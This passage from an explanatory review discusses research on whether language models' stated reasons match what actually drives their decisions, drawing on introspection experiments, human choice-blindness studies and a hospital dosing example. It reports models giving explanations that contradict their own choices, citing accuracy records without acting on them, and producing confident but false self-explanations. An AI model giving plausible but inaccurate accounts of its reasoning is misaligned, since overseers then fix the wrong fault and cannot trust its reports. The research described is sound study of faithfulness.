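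A system's trust in a source can be misplaced even when what it says about the source matches how it behaves. Pradhan and Goley asked their six models which source in the workplace thread was the most credible. The models picked the analyst 76 to 100 per cent of the time when he reported impossible statistics, and 7 to 36 per cent of the time when he gave a figure without statistics. Their stated opinion matched his influence on their estimates, but both were misplaced. Still, a colleague who heard that opinion could have told them to check the statistics.

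### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a true account of how a model decides should help an observer predict its other decisions. Suppose a model's answer is that a patient probably has heart disease, and its stated reason is his age. An observer should then expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. Their method does not use planted hints.

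The researchers had 18 models answer and explain questions about health, employment, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted the answers to 7,000 similar questions, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

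If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations carried some information about how they decided. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. When asked whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. It contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

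Some of the gain might come from any sensible explanation of the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, which suggests that these explanations are useful mostly because of general good sense rather than self-knowledge.

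Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no such advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the models were smaller and the task was different, but any special access that models have to their own reasons seems slight.

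Looking inside the model may not reveal the real reason either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which changes to the prompt would affect the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one of the tools, its descriptions had identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that made a difference.

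### Reporting an internal state

Models can sometimes detect changes inside themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added it while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. When Lindsey added the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 detected injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings.

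Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This causal requirement is a counterfactual condition like Goldberg's, applied to what the model says about itself. The model must also not have inferred the answer from its own earlier words, and it must have some internal representation of being in the state. Lindsey didn't directly demonstrate such a representation.

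In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten marked places in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Three small models found the right place 44, 54 and 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the places. The researchers had chosen concepts the models were good at locating. False alarms were common, and the Llama model reported a change in 37 per cent of the runs where there was none.

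Zou and colleagues also traced how the reports arise. A small group of components midway through the model influences whether it reports a change, and one or two later components help select the location. When the researchers reset the earlier group to its undisturbed state, the model reported fewer changes, even if the later components still carried the location. A model can therefore hold information about its own state without reporting it.

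Critics of this research suggest that the models may only be detecting that something is abnormal, without any dedicated ability to monitor themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) accordingly claims only that a model's report depends on an internal state that outsiders can't read from the text. Even a model that can notice a planted concept may not know why it believed a document.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to showing that models can state their reasons. The researchers trained models to make choices by giving random weights to the features of each option, so that one feature might matter three times as much as another. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, although they could not have guessed them from common sense. Practice at reporting made them more accurate, including about weights the researchers hadn't instilled. Researchers could run the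 same experiment with a source's date, track record and financial interests as the features.

### How well people explain themselves

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. A person may not notice something that influenced them, may not notice their own response, or may notice both and miss the connection. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves using common theories about what usually causes what, though they thought people do know what they are feeling and attending to. On this view, the traveller knows that she trusts the man, but when she says it is because he looked her in the eye, she may be repeating the popular theory that liars look away.

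People in choice-blindness experiments seem to invent reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people give for choices they didn't make are about as certain, specific and emotional as the reasons they give for real ones, so a listener would have trouble telling them apart.

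Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants in choice blindness experiments notice when their choice is swapped but say nothing. They showed 41 people photographs on a screen and swapped the chosen picture eight times. The participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, they could pick out most of the rest, bringing the total to 92 per cent. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never said anything, eight admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them.

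This suggests that participants knew what they had chosen but that their explanations were unreliable, because they gave plausible reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made. It may not explain the original result, however. Participants in that study failed to identify 70 per cent of the swaps even afterwards, and a good card trick is more convincing than the wrong picture on a screen.

People report their reasons much more accurately when the possible reasons are listed for them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes described by nine features, then say how much each feature had mattered. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies, and 0.57 in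 a third study, about films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded these participants.

People could also give accurate reports by guessing well about themselves, so Morris and colleagues paid other people to study the same choices and estimate the weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which is stronger evidence of special access than anyone has found for models.

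None of these experiments tested trust in a speaker, but they suggest that people can explain their trust better when it is based on a written track record than when it is based on a stranger's manner. If knowledge required recipients to name the cue that actually moved them, much of what people learn face to face would not count as knowledge. Fricker avoids this result by accepting "I can tell" from a recipient who knows she has the ability.

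### Citing a measured record

A model could have better evidence of its ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones than most people have of theirs. Suppose an evaluator runs several hundred matched pairs and finds that the hospital's model does as well as recipient B, accepting 95 per cent of claims from reliable sources and 20 per cent from unreliable ones. The model can't state why it distrusts a document, but it can cite these results because the hospital includes them in the model's instructions.

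How good a defence this is depends on the documents the model meets. If half of them are unreliable, 94 per cent of the documents it rejects will be unreliable, since

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

If only one in twenty documents is unreliable, the share of the model's rejections that are correct falls to 46 per cent, because it wrongly rejects more good documents than it correctly rejects bad ones. Its acceptances become easier to defend, since about 99 per cent of the documents it accepts will be reliable. A model that cited its record without knowing the proportion of unreliable documents would therefore be giving an incomplete defence of its judgements.

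With the base rate included, the record seems to supply the evidence Fricker asks for. The model relies on the evaluator's word, but Fricker's independence rule allows that. The record also avoids bootstrapping, because the evaluator independently decided which sources were reliable. It still wouldn't answer Fricker's complaint about treating speakers as barometers.

If only the evaluator has the record, the model is much like Norman, the clairvoyant who had no idea that his hunches were reliable. Goldberg could accept the model's trust in the guideline, but Fricker couldn't. The nurse who reads the model's answer is also a recipient. She can defend her trust in the model by citing the evaluator's results, even if the model has never seen them, and for most purposes her access to the record matters more than the model's.

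Giving the record to the model could still be useful. A model told that it is bad at spotting outdated guidelines could ask a pharmacist whether a guideline is current. But it might repeat its record without changing its behaviour, as Qwen3.8-27B did with the observers' records. The evaluator can test for this by changing the 20 per cent in the instructions to 90. If the model quotes the new figure but is no more cautious, it is citing the record as another plausible reason without acting on it.

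### Reasons that help someone else

A stated reason can expose a mistake even if it had nothing to do with the model's decision. Suppose the model cites the 2019 guideline as its source for the Quorvane dose, and the pharmacist knows that the hospital withdrew that guideline last year. She can correct the dose even if the model got it some other way. Without a stated reason, she would have had to recognise that the dose itself was wrong.

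To correct the *model*, the hospital needs to know why the model actually relied on the old guideline. A plausible but wrong explanation could lead the hospital to fix the wrong thing. If the hospital deletes the guideline but the model was following whichever document came first, the model may recommend the same dose tomorrow from another bad document.

Training models to explain their behaviour doesn't reliably make their explanations accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on detailed explanations of their behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak observers predict what the models would do, but misled strong observers because their confident, specific claims were often false. The strong observers could presumably already predict well without the explanations.

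It is safer to treat an explanation as a guess and test it. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the model gave as decisive in its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code. They suspected that it was relying on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after they changed the names to "a" and "b". A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them one or two dollars. The hospital could run the same kind of test by putting an older date on the guideline and asking for the dose again.
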